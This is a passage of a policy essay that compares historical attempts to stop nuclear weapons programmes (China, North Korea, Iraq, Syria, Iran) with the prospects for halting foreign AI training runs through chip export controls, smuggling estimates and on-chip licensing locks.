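A nuclear weapon needs a few kilograms of plutonium or a larger amount of highly enriched uranium, and producing either takes big industrial plants. A reactor makes plutonium, which chemists separate from the spent fuel. An enrichment plant raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 from its natural level of under 1% to around 90%. These plants take years to build, and foreign governments have often noticed them long before the first bomb was ready. Nuclear weapons programs are therefore the best-documented test of whether watching a project gives other states control over it.

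### China, 1955 to 1964

Mao Zedong authorised a full-scale nuclear programme in January 1955. Five years later China was building an enrichment plant at Lanzhou, a fuel plant at Baotou, a plutonium reactor at Jiuquan and a test site at Lop Nur, and Soviet technical help was ending. Burr and Richelson (2000) used declassified American files in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* to reconstruct what US officials saw and what they considered doing about it.

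American intelligence started with very little information about China's nuclear plants. It had aerial photographs of Lanzhou from September 1959, but China announced none of the plants and gave them names like Plant 404. Satellites and spy planes then supplied many more photographs. The CORONA satellites had completed only two successful missions by December 1960 but flew 24 more between January 1961 and June 1963, and pilots from Taiwan flew American U-2s over the mainland.

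US analysts found China's nuclear facilities but misjudged them. They assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and took an installation at Baotou for a plutonium reactor, apparently because it looked like a French one. They thought the Lanzhou plant had room for only about 1,800 of the 4,000 compressor stages it would need to make weapons-grade uranium, but it produced its first satisfactory material in January 1964. When a satellite photographed Lop Nur in December 1961, nobody in Washington recognised it as a possible test site.

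In January 1963 President Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the CIA that the president thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable". That April the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to coerce China, from propaganda through blockade, sabotage and air attack to the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. They called overt force unrealistic, but thought Soviet cooperation could make the difference between escalation and a quick Chinese surrender. In July Kennedy's envoy sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who was not interested and predicted that China would become more restrained once it had the bomb.

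In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed commando raids. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as Baotou without being shot down. The Joint Chiefs completed a plan for a conventional air attack in December, but it needed so many sorties that they also suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same sites.

Meanwhile Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because American forces could reach China and Chinese forces could not reach America. In April 1964 he examined four ways of attacking the programme. Only a covert raid looked politically feasible, and he estimated that a successful attack would delay the programme by perhaps four or five years. China would probably then rebuild underground behind stronger air defences. He also warned that Washington might not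 know where all the targets were and that China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.

President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers met on 15 September 1964 and decided that they would rather let China test than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". The president agreed the same day. He was running for re-election as the candidate of peace, and he didn't want the war in Vietnam to become a war with China. Bundy tried the Soviets once more ten days later, but their ambassador took a Chinese bomb for granted. On 15 October a CIA scientific office reported that a test could come at any time and would probably come within six to eight months. China exploded its first bomb the next day. Debris that American aircraft collected from the cloud contained uranium-235.

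Washington had known about the programme for years and had publicly predicted a test more than two weeks before it happened. In the chain from sight to stop, *d* was high for the programme as a whole, but *r*, the chance that someone would decide to act, was low. Better photographs would have helped little, because the advisers who held back in September were not waiting for proof.

The misreading could still have ruined an attack. Robert Johnson thought a Taiwanese team might be able to destroy Baotou, but that hitting Lanzhou as well would require nearly simultaneous raids, which might be hard to coordinate. Baotou held no plutonium reactor, however, and Lanzhou was already producing the material for the bomb. A raid on Baotou alone would probably have risked a war without preventing the October test.

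Watching gave officials in Washington time to prepare a statement reassuring American allies, though it did not give them control. They also announced the coming test themselves to reduce its effect. Burr and Richelson describe the reaction in most of the world as fairly restrained, although in Taiwan it was far from restrained.

### North Korea, 1992 to 2006

In North Korea, the evidence came from inspectors the country had let in. In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, found that samples from the Yongbyon complex pointed to more plutonium work than North Korea had declared. The agency asked to see two more sites, and in March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have promised not to build nuclear weapons.

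The crisis peaked in 1994, when North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its Yongbyon reactor. The rods contained enough plutonium for several bombs. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, a survey of attacks and near-attacks, Fuhrmann quotes William Perry, then the US defence secretary, as saying the United States was "prepared to risk a war to stop it". South Korea had considered raiding Yongbyon as early as 1991. But Seoul lies within range of North Korean artillery, and Fuhrmann attributes the American decision not to attack partly to the likely military consequences.

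The two governments signed the Agreed Framework that October. North Korea froze its plutonium plants under inspection in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors less suited to producing bomb material. Roberts notes that the American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, said sanctions played an important part in persuading North Korea to agree.

The freeze on plutonium held for eight years, longer than the delay Robert Johnson had expected from an air attack on China. But it depended on North Korea's continuing consent and left the fuel rods in the country. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of a secret effort to enrich uranium, and the oil deliveries stopped soon afterwards. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, left the treaty in January 2003 and extracted plutonium from the stored rods. It tested a bomb in October 2006. The expulsion of the inspectors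 was impossible to miss, but the United States, which was about to invade Iraq, did not use force in response. It had not used force against China in 1964 either, when it faced the same question Iklé had raised about what follows detection.

### Osirak and al-Kibar

Iraq's Osirak reactor, near Baghdad, was highly visible to other countries because France had sold it to Iraq and the IAEA inspected it. According to an article from USC Dornsife, a college of the University of Southern California, France had also promised to shut the reactor down if it detected weapons work. Iranian aircraft damaged it slightly in September 1980, in the first days of the Iran-Iraq War. Israeli aircraft destroyed it in June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

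Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), a history based on new Iraqi sources, found that the raid had mixed results, though it had for years been the standard example of a successful preventive strike. It set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but it also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The new programme was very inefficient, yet by 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Her policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), adds that Iraq wanted experience from Osirak for a later reactor that would be free of inspectors and better suited to making plutonium for weapons. It had not meant to make that plutonium at Osirak.

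RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012) cites the political scientist Dan Reiter's estimate that Iraq's nuclear program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. These figures are secondhand and cannot show what Iraq would have spent if Israel had not bombed the reactor, but they fit Braut-Hegghammer's account that the Iraqi government became far more determined after the raid.

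The raid's defenders can point out that Iraq never got a bomb. It was still pursuing the slower route when American forces went to war with it in 1991, and without the raid it might have been further ahead. Nobody can now settle that, because it depends on whether Iraq would have started a serious programme anyway and whether inspectors and French technicians would have noticed. The raid's effect on visibility is clearer. Foreigners worked at the centre of Iraq's nuclear effort before 1981, but Iraq hid the effort afterwards, and in 1991 American bombers missed some of the plants because the United States did not know they existed.

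Syria's reactor at al-Kibar is a stronger case for striking. Syria built it in the desert with North Korean help and did not declare it. American officials later said that they had noticed the building before 2007 but understood what it was only that year, when they obtained photographs taken inside. Israel asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. According to Fuhrmann, Bush thought the mission would be easy but feared the reaction to an unannounced attack on a sovereign country. Israel carried out the strike itself that September, before the reactor had started up. Few foreign leaders objected. Syria bulldozed the ruins, did not retaliate, and is not known to have tried again.

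Israel learned of Syria's reactor at al-Kibar in time and destroyed it, and Syria neither retaliated nor rebuilt. The reactor was a single unfinished building that Syria could not replace without foreign help.

### What makes states attack, and what attacks achieve

Fuhrmann and Kreps's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010) is the first large statistical study of when states use force against nuclear programmes. It covers all known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. States were more likely to attack or seriously consider it if they had previously been in violent conflict with the target, if the target's government was highly autocratic, or if the two states had opposed foreign-policy interests. Fuhrmann and Kreps found very little support for the idea that fear of retaliation or international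 condemnation deters attackers.

Earlier violent conflict had a coefficient of 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, which puts the estimate about 2.8 standard errors from zero. An estimate that far from zero would be rare if past conflict made no difference. In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran the analysis using Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and code and got the same result. This confirms the calculation but does not test whether Fuhrmann and Kreps found the right cases and classified them correctly.

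Their result on retaliation is hard to square with the case histories. Fuhrmann himself writes that Washington spared China and North Korea partly because it thought the military consequences would be too severe. One possible explanation is that the data include attacks that states only considered. Kennedy's advisers spent two years on plans to attack China, so China appears in the data as a target even though the United States never attacked. Fear of retaliation may stop a president from ordering an attack without doing much to stop officials from considering one. Fuhrmann's survey contains several cases of that kind. India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute. The Soviet Union considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites during the 1969 border crisis but did not attack them.

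Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, summarise this work together with a second study, published in 2011, on whether attacks delay the target. They examined 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. The peacetime attacks caused only short delays. The wartime attacks were less effective because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important plants were. Only the raids on Osirak and al-Kibar took place in peacetime, so the finding that peacetime attacks cause delay rests on two targets, and historians still disagree about one of them.

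Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that the successful attacks came well before a bomb was close, when the attacker has the weakest legal case and can expect the most criticism. Robert Johnson faced a similar problem in 1964. He thought other governments might accept action against China if it was openly breaking a worldwide arms-control treaty, but he expected China to test its bomb before anyone could negotiate such a treaty.

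Losing a supplier can also delay a programme. After the Osirak raid, France refused to help Iraq's programme any further. During the Second World War, the Allies needed repeated attacks to cut off just one material, the heavy water that German scientists wanted for a reactor. Germany's main source was a plant in occupied Norway. A British commando raid on the plant failed in 1942, bombers set production back by a few months in November 1943, and saboteurs sank a ferry carrying the remaining stock in 1944.

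People who believe in visibility can fairly cite cases that a list of attacks leaves out, in which a government gave way before anyone considered bombing it. In 1976, American pressure led South Korea to drop its plan to buy a French plutonium-separation plant. In 1988, Taiwan closed a research reactor after a senior nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA left for the United States. In both cases, American knowledge of the programme led to a halt without an attack. But both governments relied on the United States to defend them, and a threat to withdraw that protection would not work on a rival.

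### Iran, 2015 to 2026

Outsiders have watched Iran's programme more closely than any of the others. Under the 2015 agreement, Iran accepted a 3.67% limit on enrichment and a 300-kilogram limit on its stock of enriched uranium. It also gave inspectors daily access to its main plants and let them monitor the workshops that made its centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb, compared with two or three months before. The IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to these limits when President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018. The agreement had combined visibility with leverage, and it ended because of a political decision in Washington rather than anything new that inspectors had found.

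Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. In 2021 it cut back the inspectors' access and started enriching uranium to 60%, a level with hardly any civilian use. The IAEA reported most of this within weeks, but its reports did not make Iran stop.

Fuhrmann and Kreps argued in 2012 that an attack on Iran was less likely than the news suggested, partly because Iran and Israel had never fought a direct war. They also doubted that an attack would work, because Iran had spread out its plants, might have secret ones, depended little on foreign suppliers and had the people to rebuild. The first reason no longer held by 2024, when Iran and Israel twice exchanged direct fire. Israel attacked on 13 June 2025. Nine days later, American bombers hit the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, and cruise missiles from an American submarine hit the complex at Isfahan.

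An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the attacks had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon soon spoke of up to two years. The delay depends largely on what happened to the roughly 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% that the IAEA estimated Iran held on the day of the first attack. By the agency's measure, that would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. It fits into containers roughly the size of diving cylinders, which can be moved by truck.

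In July 2025 Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged sites, but by November they had still not checked the stock of highly enriched uranium, and the agency said it had lost continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record that lets it match one count to the next. It still had no verified figure when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in 2026. Satellites can show craters, blocked tunnels and fresh digging, but inspectors need to reach the containers and measure them to establish how much uranium is left and where it is. They also need to know how many centrifuges Iran has built since 2021 to rule out a secret enrichment plant. Bombing can't establish either number, and it has made Iran less willing to let inspectors do so.

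The quick return to war is also relevant to the idea that an attacker can simply repeat the strike whenever the target rebuilds. In her Belfer Center brief, Braut-Hegghammer doubted that repeated strikes would be a lasting solution. She expected states with little nuclear infrastructure to be the most likely to give up after an attack, but thought that states that had mastered the whole process, such as Iran, might speed up.

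| Case | Power to retaliate | Dependence on outside supply | One decisive site? | Speed of rebuilding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1964 | High, against Taiwan and American bases | Low once Soviet help ended | No | Four or five years, by an American estimate | No attack; test in 1964 |
| North Korea, 1994–2006 | High, against Seoul | Low for plutonium, high for fuel oil | Yongbyon, for plutonium only | Restarted within months of the freeze ending | Eight-year freeze; test in 2006 |
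| Iraq, 1981 | Low; already at war with Iran | High, on France | Yes, for the reactor route | Reactor never rebuilt; near the threshold by another route in ten years | Bombed; secret programme followed |
| Syria, 2007 | Limited, and not used | High, on North Korea | Yes | No known attempt | Bombed; programme ended |
| Iran, 2025–2026 | Considerable: missiles and Gulf shipping | Low | No | Disputed, from months to two years | Bombed; uranium stock unverified |

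The five cases differ much more in what the target could do about an attack than in whether outsiders knew about the programme. Israel acted alone against two weak countries that relied on foreign builders, and it achieved a lasting halt in one of them. China and North Korea could hurt their opponents badly, and both tested nuclear weapons. Five cases prove little, and each had its own causes, but none of them shows outsiders stopping a determined great power because they could see what it was doing.

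### From reactors to data centres

The lesson about great powers probably carries over to AI, because it concerns retaliation and has little to do with the technology. The lesson about misreading probably does too. American analysts expected China to build its bomb the way others had, so they undervalued the plant that mattered. An observer who expects the next advance in AI to need a giant training run could likewise undervalue a short, cheap one.

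States have less time to act in the AI case. China took almost ten years from Mao's decision to the first test, and Washington spent about half that time studying photographs and looking for a partner. An outsider who notices a new AI site when crews start clearing the land may have about two years before a model is finished. The paradox that Fuhrmann and Kreps found is also stronger for AI, because the best moment to act against a data centre would be during construction, when nobody can show what it is for and no treaty forbids it.

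The biggest difference between nuclear programmes and AI projects is that a model can be copied. A state has to produce its uranium kilogram by kilogram, and inspectors can weigh it. Iraq had no backup of its Osirak reactor. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fit on a drive the size of a paperback, so a finished model can easily survive the loss of its data centre. Developers also save copies during training in case of faults, so a project that has lost its data centre could carry on from the last saved copy if it has enough chips elsewhere.

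Delaying an AI project also differs from delaying a nuclear one, because the resources needed may shrink in the meantime. A state that rebuilds an enrichment plant two years later needs as much enriched uranium for a bomb as before. But if the compute needed for a given AI capability falls sixfold a year, a developer that restarts after two years needs only a thirty-sixth as much to reach its old goal. That delay may be enough for an attacker that wants to stay ahead, since its own models will have improved by then, but it is much less useful to one that wants nobody to have the capability.

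Civilian use complicated the nuclear cases too. Osirak was formally a civilian reactor, and so was Iran's power station at Bushehr, which Iraq bombed repeatedly during the Iran-Iraq War. But nuclear inspectors can collect physical evidence. A dust sample can show that a plant has enriched uranium to 60%, which its owner must then explain. Training an AI model leaves no comparable residue. The same chips may serve a bank or a hospital the next day, so an attack on them would harm civilians much more than the raid on al-Kibar did, since that site had not yet produced anything.

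The programmes in the table also belonged to governments, whereas private firms do much of the work on AI. Firms announce their projects to attract investors and staff, which China's nuclear planners did not need to do. But the French refusal after 1981 suggests that who owns a project may matter less than who supplies its equipment. A developer that must import its chips is in something like Iraq's position, while one whose country can make them is closer to China's position in 1964.

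## Can withholding chips stop a run that others can see?

Almost every country imports its AI chips, and none makes them entirely by itself. The United States designs most of them but relies on factories in Taiwan, memory from South Korea and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands. A government that objects to a foreign training run can therefore respond without force by withholding chips or what is needed to make them. But a developer trains its model on chips it already has, so the timing of the cutoff matters.

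### Where governments can cut the supply

An AI chip is a package that holds several pieces of silicon, called dies. The logic dies do the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to them hold the weights and data and deliver them fast enough to keep the logic dies busy.

A new chip starts as a design, most often from Nvidia. A factory then builds the logic dies in layers on a disc of silicon. A lithography machine projects each layer's pattern onto the disc with light, and the finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet light, which only ASML's machines use. Memory makers stack thin memory dies to form HBM. Koopmanschap and Barten name only three companies that do this: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. In the last step, packaging, a plant mounts the logic dies and the memory on a shared base with thousands of very fine connections. TSMC dominates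 this step too.

| Step | Main suppliers | Governments that can refuse | China's alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | United States | Huawei, Cambricon |
| Lithography | ASML | Netherlands | Older machines; advanced ones of its own unlikely before 2030 |
| Making logic dies | TSMC | Taiwan | SMIC, at about half the transistor density |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | CXMT and XMC, in small volumes |
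| Packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Domestic plants with uncertain yields |

The United States has more influence than the table suggests. The Russian report *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (CNews, 2026) notes that some US rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American equipment.

A chip needs all of these parts, so the scarcest one limits output. Problems at one step also affect the next. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, cannot buy extreme-ultraviolet machines, so it uses an older type with a longer wavelength and exposes the same layer several times, which is slower and more likely to cause defects. If defects land at random with a density of *D* per square centimetre, the share of dies of area *A* that have no defects is exp(−*DA*).

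Suppose *D* is 0.2, a number invented for illustration. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, used logic dies of about 6.65 square centimetres in its Ascend 910C, and 26% of those would work. The dies in its newer Ascend 950 are about 4 square centimetres, and 45% would work. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank the dies to improve yield as it came to depend more on SMIC. The trade-off is that each die has less computing power.

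### What an embargo can reach

An embargo stops future deliveries of chips, but a developer can keep using the chips it has already installed if it has electricity, cooling and some spare parts. Most countries can supply the electricity and cooling themselves.

The 145-day run on 100,000 H100s described earlier would use a small share of a large country's chips. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million H100-equivalents to China at the end of 2025, so the run would occupy 8.9% of its stock. Counting in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips matters because Chinese companies own many weak chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts China's share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5%, and 1.12 million is 5.5% of the 20.2 million total.

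Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates this unit by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations by the H100's. An Ascend 950 counts as about half an H100, so a Chinese developer would need 200,000 of them to match 100,000 H100s. The H20, which Nvidia weakened to comply with American rules, counts as about 15% of an H100, so the developer would need some 670,000. Either cluster would make up 8.9% of the national stock. But a cluster with more chips loses more time to communication between them. If the chips ran at 30% of their top speed instead of 40%, the run would take 193 days. If the developer had only 100,000 Ascend 950s, the run would take 290 days at 40%. Using weaker chips makes the run longer or requires a bigger building, but it doesn't prevent the run.

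One developer could not easily gather a tenth of the country's chips, which belong to many companies, but it might not have to. Huawei's campus at Horinger held 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, enough to finish the same run in about six months, even though Epoch AI puts its capacity at only 7% of Colossus 2's.

If outsiders impose an embargo on the day they notice a run, the chance that their action stops it (*s*) is close to zero. Their odds are better if they notice the site while crews are still clearing land, because the chips may not have arrived. Even then, the developer could move chips from elsewhere in the country.

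An embargo can do more over several years. Suppose a perfect embargo froze China's stock at 1.12 million H100-equivalents. If the largest runs grew as fast as the record data centres, doubling every seven months, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need the whole stock after about three and a half doublings, or two years. After that, China could no longer compete to train the largest models. It could still reach any particular capability, because better methods would let the same chips do more. At the central estimate, the compute required falls sixfold each year, so chips that take 145 days to train a model now could train an equally capable one in 24 days a year later.

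### What Washington will sell and what Beijing will buy

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Chinese customers then bought almost $18 billion worth of H20 chips, about 220,000 H100-equivalents, before Washington began requiring licences for them in April 2025. Washington relented in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip.

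The H200 followed a similar course. It is an H100 with more and faster memory, and President Trump agreed to its sale to China in December 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licences. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, including that a laboratory in the United States test the chips, that importers pay a 25% tariff as the chips pass through the country, and that shipments to China and Macau not exceed half the number shipped to American customers. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could allow exports of up to a million chips.

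Far fewer H200s seem to have arrived. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland and Hong Kong. ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, under import licences that China grants case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's allowance, understood to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason.

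Reuters reported that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. But Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales for the quarter would cover only about 80,000 at an assumed $30,000 each. Nvidia may not yet have booked most of the chips in Hong Kong as sales, or the estimate may be too high. If the estimate is right, Beijing turned away enough computing power to increase China's stock by half.

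A Chinese government that keeps out chips Washington has already approved weakens the threat to cut off supplies, because that threat works only on a customer who wants the goods. It gives up speed now so that it will have less to lose later, much as Iklé's violator would try to get around the reaction in advance.

The US government has meanwhile tightened its export controls again. In May 2026 it confirmed that Chinese-owned subsidiaries need licences for advanced chips wherever they are, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. On 16 November it limited sales to foreign data centres that plan to give Chinese companies remote access, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures.

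Congress was close to going further in early December. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act, though Congress had not yet passed the act. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Under the Match Act, which covers chipmaking machines, American officials would first negotiate with allies and then, if necessary, impose controls on foreign companies such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. An earlier draft barred these companies from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the current one only makes them ask for permission. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher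 China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the administration had given technical advice on the bills without endorsing them.

### How many chips arrive anyway

In the largest official smuggling case, prosecutors accuse several employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) converts this to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of it to China, in April and May 2025, though other passages suggest that prosecutors believe at least half of the hardware reached China. A plea deal in a much smaller case covers 1,776 chips.

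Indictments and press investigations together allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted or gone missing by the end of 2025. Courts have not tested most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China, but nobody knows how many other shipments escaped notice. Epoch AI assumes a detection rate between 10% and 80%, and its median estimate is 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Customs records offer a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes this mismatch as consistent with smuggling.

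The 1.12 million leaves out smuggled chips. Adding the median estimate of 660,000 gives 1.78 million, and a run on 100,000 H100-equivalents would then use under 6% of the stock. Even the low estimate of smuggled chips would cover almost three such runs if one developer could gather them. But 660,000 is only about 3% of the world total, so smuggling does much more to make a single run possible than to close the gap with American companies.

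### What China can make itself

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and would make 1.5 million in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's 2026 output, which comes to 23 million by the same measure. The gap is reassuring for someone worried about a Chinese lead, but not for someone who wants to prevent a particular run, because 880,000 is more than three quarters of everything China was thought to own legally a year earlier.

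These chips also lengthen the estimate of how long an embargo takes to work. If China's stock kept growing by almost 80% a year, frontier-sized runs would outgrow it in about four years instead of two.

Whether China can keep up that growth depends mainly on memory. According to Epoch AI, the output for 2026 breaks down as follows.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Likely memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
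| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

If each 950 is worth half an H100, the chips with foreign memory account for more than 40% of the year's computing power. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will have used up its stockpile by the end of 2026. It expects that if Huawei has only Chinese HBM, its output will stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times as much HBM as China itself supplies in 2028 would raise that to only about 11%.

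Even the 240,000 may be too high. Downing (2026) writes in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was yet producing HBM in volume in November, although Huawei was shipping its own brand of HBM without naming the manufacturer. Prices suggest a severe shortage. CNews, citing Reuters, reported in September that Chinese AI chips had risen in price by 20% to 50% in two months and that the 950DT was listed at over $37,000. Epoch AI had assumed a price of about $20,000, at which Nvidia's B300 offers 3.4 times as much computing per dollar as the 950DT. At $37,000, the B300 offers more than six times as much.

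Huawei is still speeding up and has brought its next chip, the Ascend 960, forward by three quarters to early 2027, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). This is Huawei's own account, and the company didn't say how many of the chips it could make.

Companies can train a leading model on Chinese chips, but there is little evidence that they do so routinely. Huawei's researchers reported in May 2025 that they had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion weights, on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30% of their top speed. Meituan's claim about 50,000 domestic chips would be a much bigger step if outsiders could confirm it. But the Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to train a new model on Ascend chips and had gone back to Nvidia's. In September 2026 the business magazine Inc. Russia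 reported that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still trained on Nvidia chips and used domestic ones mainly for inference.

DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia. That is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and it would provide about as much computing power as 80,000 H100s. If DeepSeek trains a leading model there, foreign governments will have had no chips to withhold from the run.

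### Locks inside the chip

A control that stays with the chip after the sale could act on a run in progress, but only one of the two main designs could stop the run.

Location verification works by timing a chip's reply to a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. A regulator could use this method to learn that a chip sold to a customer in one country is now in another, but not to find out what the chip is computing or to switch it off.

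Offline licensing would add a way to stop a run. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a chip that works only while it holds a current licence from a regulator. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, since its owner can load the licence as a file. If licences lasted 30 days, a regulator that stopped renewing them could halt a 145-day run within a month.

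Petrie thinks manufacturers could add this within about a year by updating the firmware, the built-in software that operates a chip. The H100 appears to have the necessary protections already. It can reject firmware that Nvidia has not signed and block a return to an older version. Someone with physical access could still attack the hardware, but Petrie expects that to be expensive and hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

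A firmware update can add the lock to chips that Nvidia sold years ago only if the owner installs it, and a developer who expects a foreign regulator to shut down its chips will keep the old version. The lock therefore works only on chips that ship with it or whose owners accept it, which excludes China's existing stock and every chip Huawei makes.

Buyers also know about proposals to control chips after sale. American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip could be tracked or shut down remotely, citing calls in Washington for tracking. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches. China then restricted the H20, though its government also wanted companies to buy Chinese chips and may have welcomed a security argument for doing so. Either way, a lock strong enough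 to stop a national project gives that project's government a good reason to buy elsewhere. Buyers are more likely to accept such a lock if they have no other supplier and don't expect Washington to oppose their plans.

The proposed American law is modest by comparison. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text that a House committee passed in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, and periodic inspections would count as a mechanism. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the chips first. Nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits to avoid this problem.

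The industry has given different accounts of whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to adopt software that can report where its chips are. The announcement settles much of the argument about feasibility, at least for customers who cooperate.

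### Does denial keep a rival behind?

Supporters of export controls usually claim that the controls keep China's developers behind, rather than that they can stop a run. In their view, this gives other countries more time and makes a Chinese lead less likely. Huawei's output is the best evidence that the controls hold China back. The company has money, engineers, government support and more customers than it can serve, but it produces less than a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia because it cannot get the best chipmaking machines or enough memory. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that Chinese chips come with unstable and poorly documented software, which gives developers another reason to prefer Western chips.

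Critics, including Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, argue that keeping American companies out of China gives the market to their Chinese competitors. Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing power in China during the pause in H20 sales. Each new customer helps Huawei pay for its next chip and find faults in its software. On this view, controls delay China temporarily but permanently reduce American influence, because an embargo can't threaten a country that has its own supply chain.

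The answer depends on what the controls cover. The critics' argument is much stronger against a ban on finished chips, which sends Chinese customers to Huawei, than against a ban on machines and memory, which limits what Huawei can sell them. Steep price rises suggest that Huawei already has all the demand it can use, so another customer gives it more money but not, for now, more memory. Beijing also kept out most of the H200 chips, which counts against the idea that Washington could restore China's dependence by selling more. The critics can answer that Beijing learned to do this from years of controls.

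One way to test the two views is to measure how far Chinese models trail American ones. Epoch AI did this in January 2026, using the same kind of capability scale as Ho and colleagues. It found that the best Chinese models had trailed by an average of 7 months since 2023, with gaps of 4 to 14 months.

A shortage of compute could explain a lag of about that length. In Ho and colleagues' formula, a developer with *R* times less compute and equally good methods is behind by 0.168 × ln *R* points, and the frontier advances by about 0.55 points a year. The lag in years is therefore

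0.168 × ln *R* ÷ 0.55.

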